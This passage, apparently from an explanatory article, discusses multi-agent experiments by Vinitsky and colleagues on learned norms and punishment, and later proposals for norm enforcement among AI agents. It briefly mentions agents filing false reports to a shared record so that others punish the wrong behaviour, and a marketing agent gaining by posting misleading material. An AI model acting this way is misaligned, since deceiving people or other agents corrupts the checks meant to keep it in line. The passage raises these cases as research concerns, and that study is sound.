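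Even so, Vinitsky and colleagues supplied much of the enforcement by providing the beam, the shared record and the motive to punish. The environments also made misconduct easier to recognise by changing agents' colour according to their recent behaviour. Because the motive was built in, the experiments don't show who would punish when doing so harms the punisher, a task selfish agents might leave to others, as in Diplomacy.

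Learned norms can also be useless or harmful, because the process reinforces whatever the group already punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that a group may settle on a worse norm than it could have. A public record that agents can write to would also be an obvious target for false reports, which could teach others to punish the wrong behaviour.

Later work applies these ideas to current AI agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a proposal for systems with "normative competence" (the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust) and for agents that help enforce rules and norms. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) considers agents that compete in shared environments, such as a marketing agent that may gain by posting misleading material. Such competition would be a harder test than the earlier simulations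 if the agents also had to choose whether to spend their own resources on punishing others.
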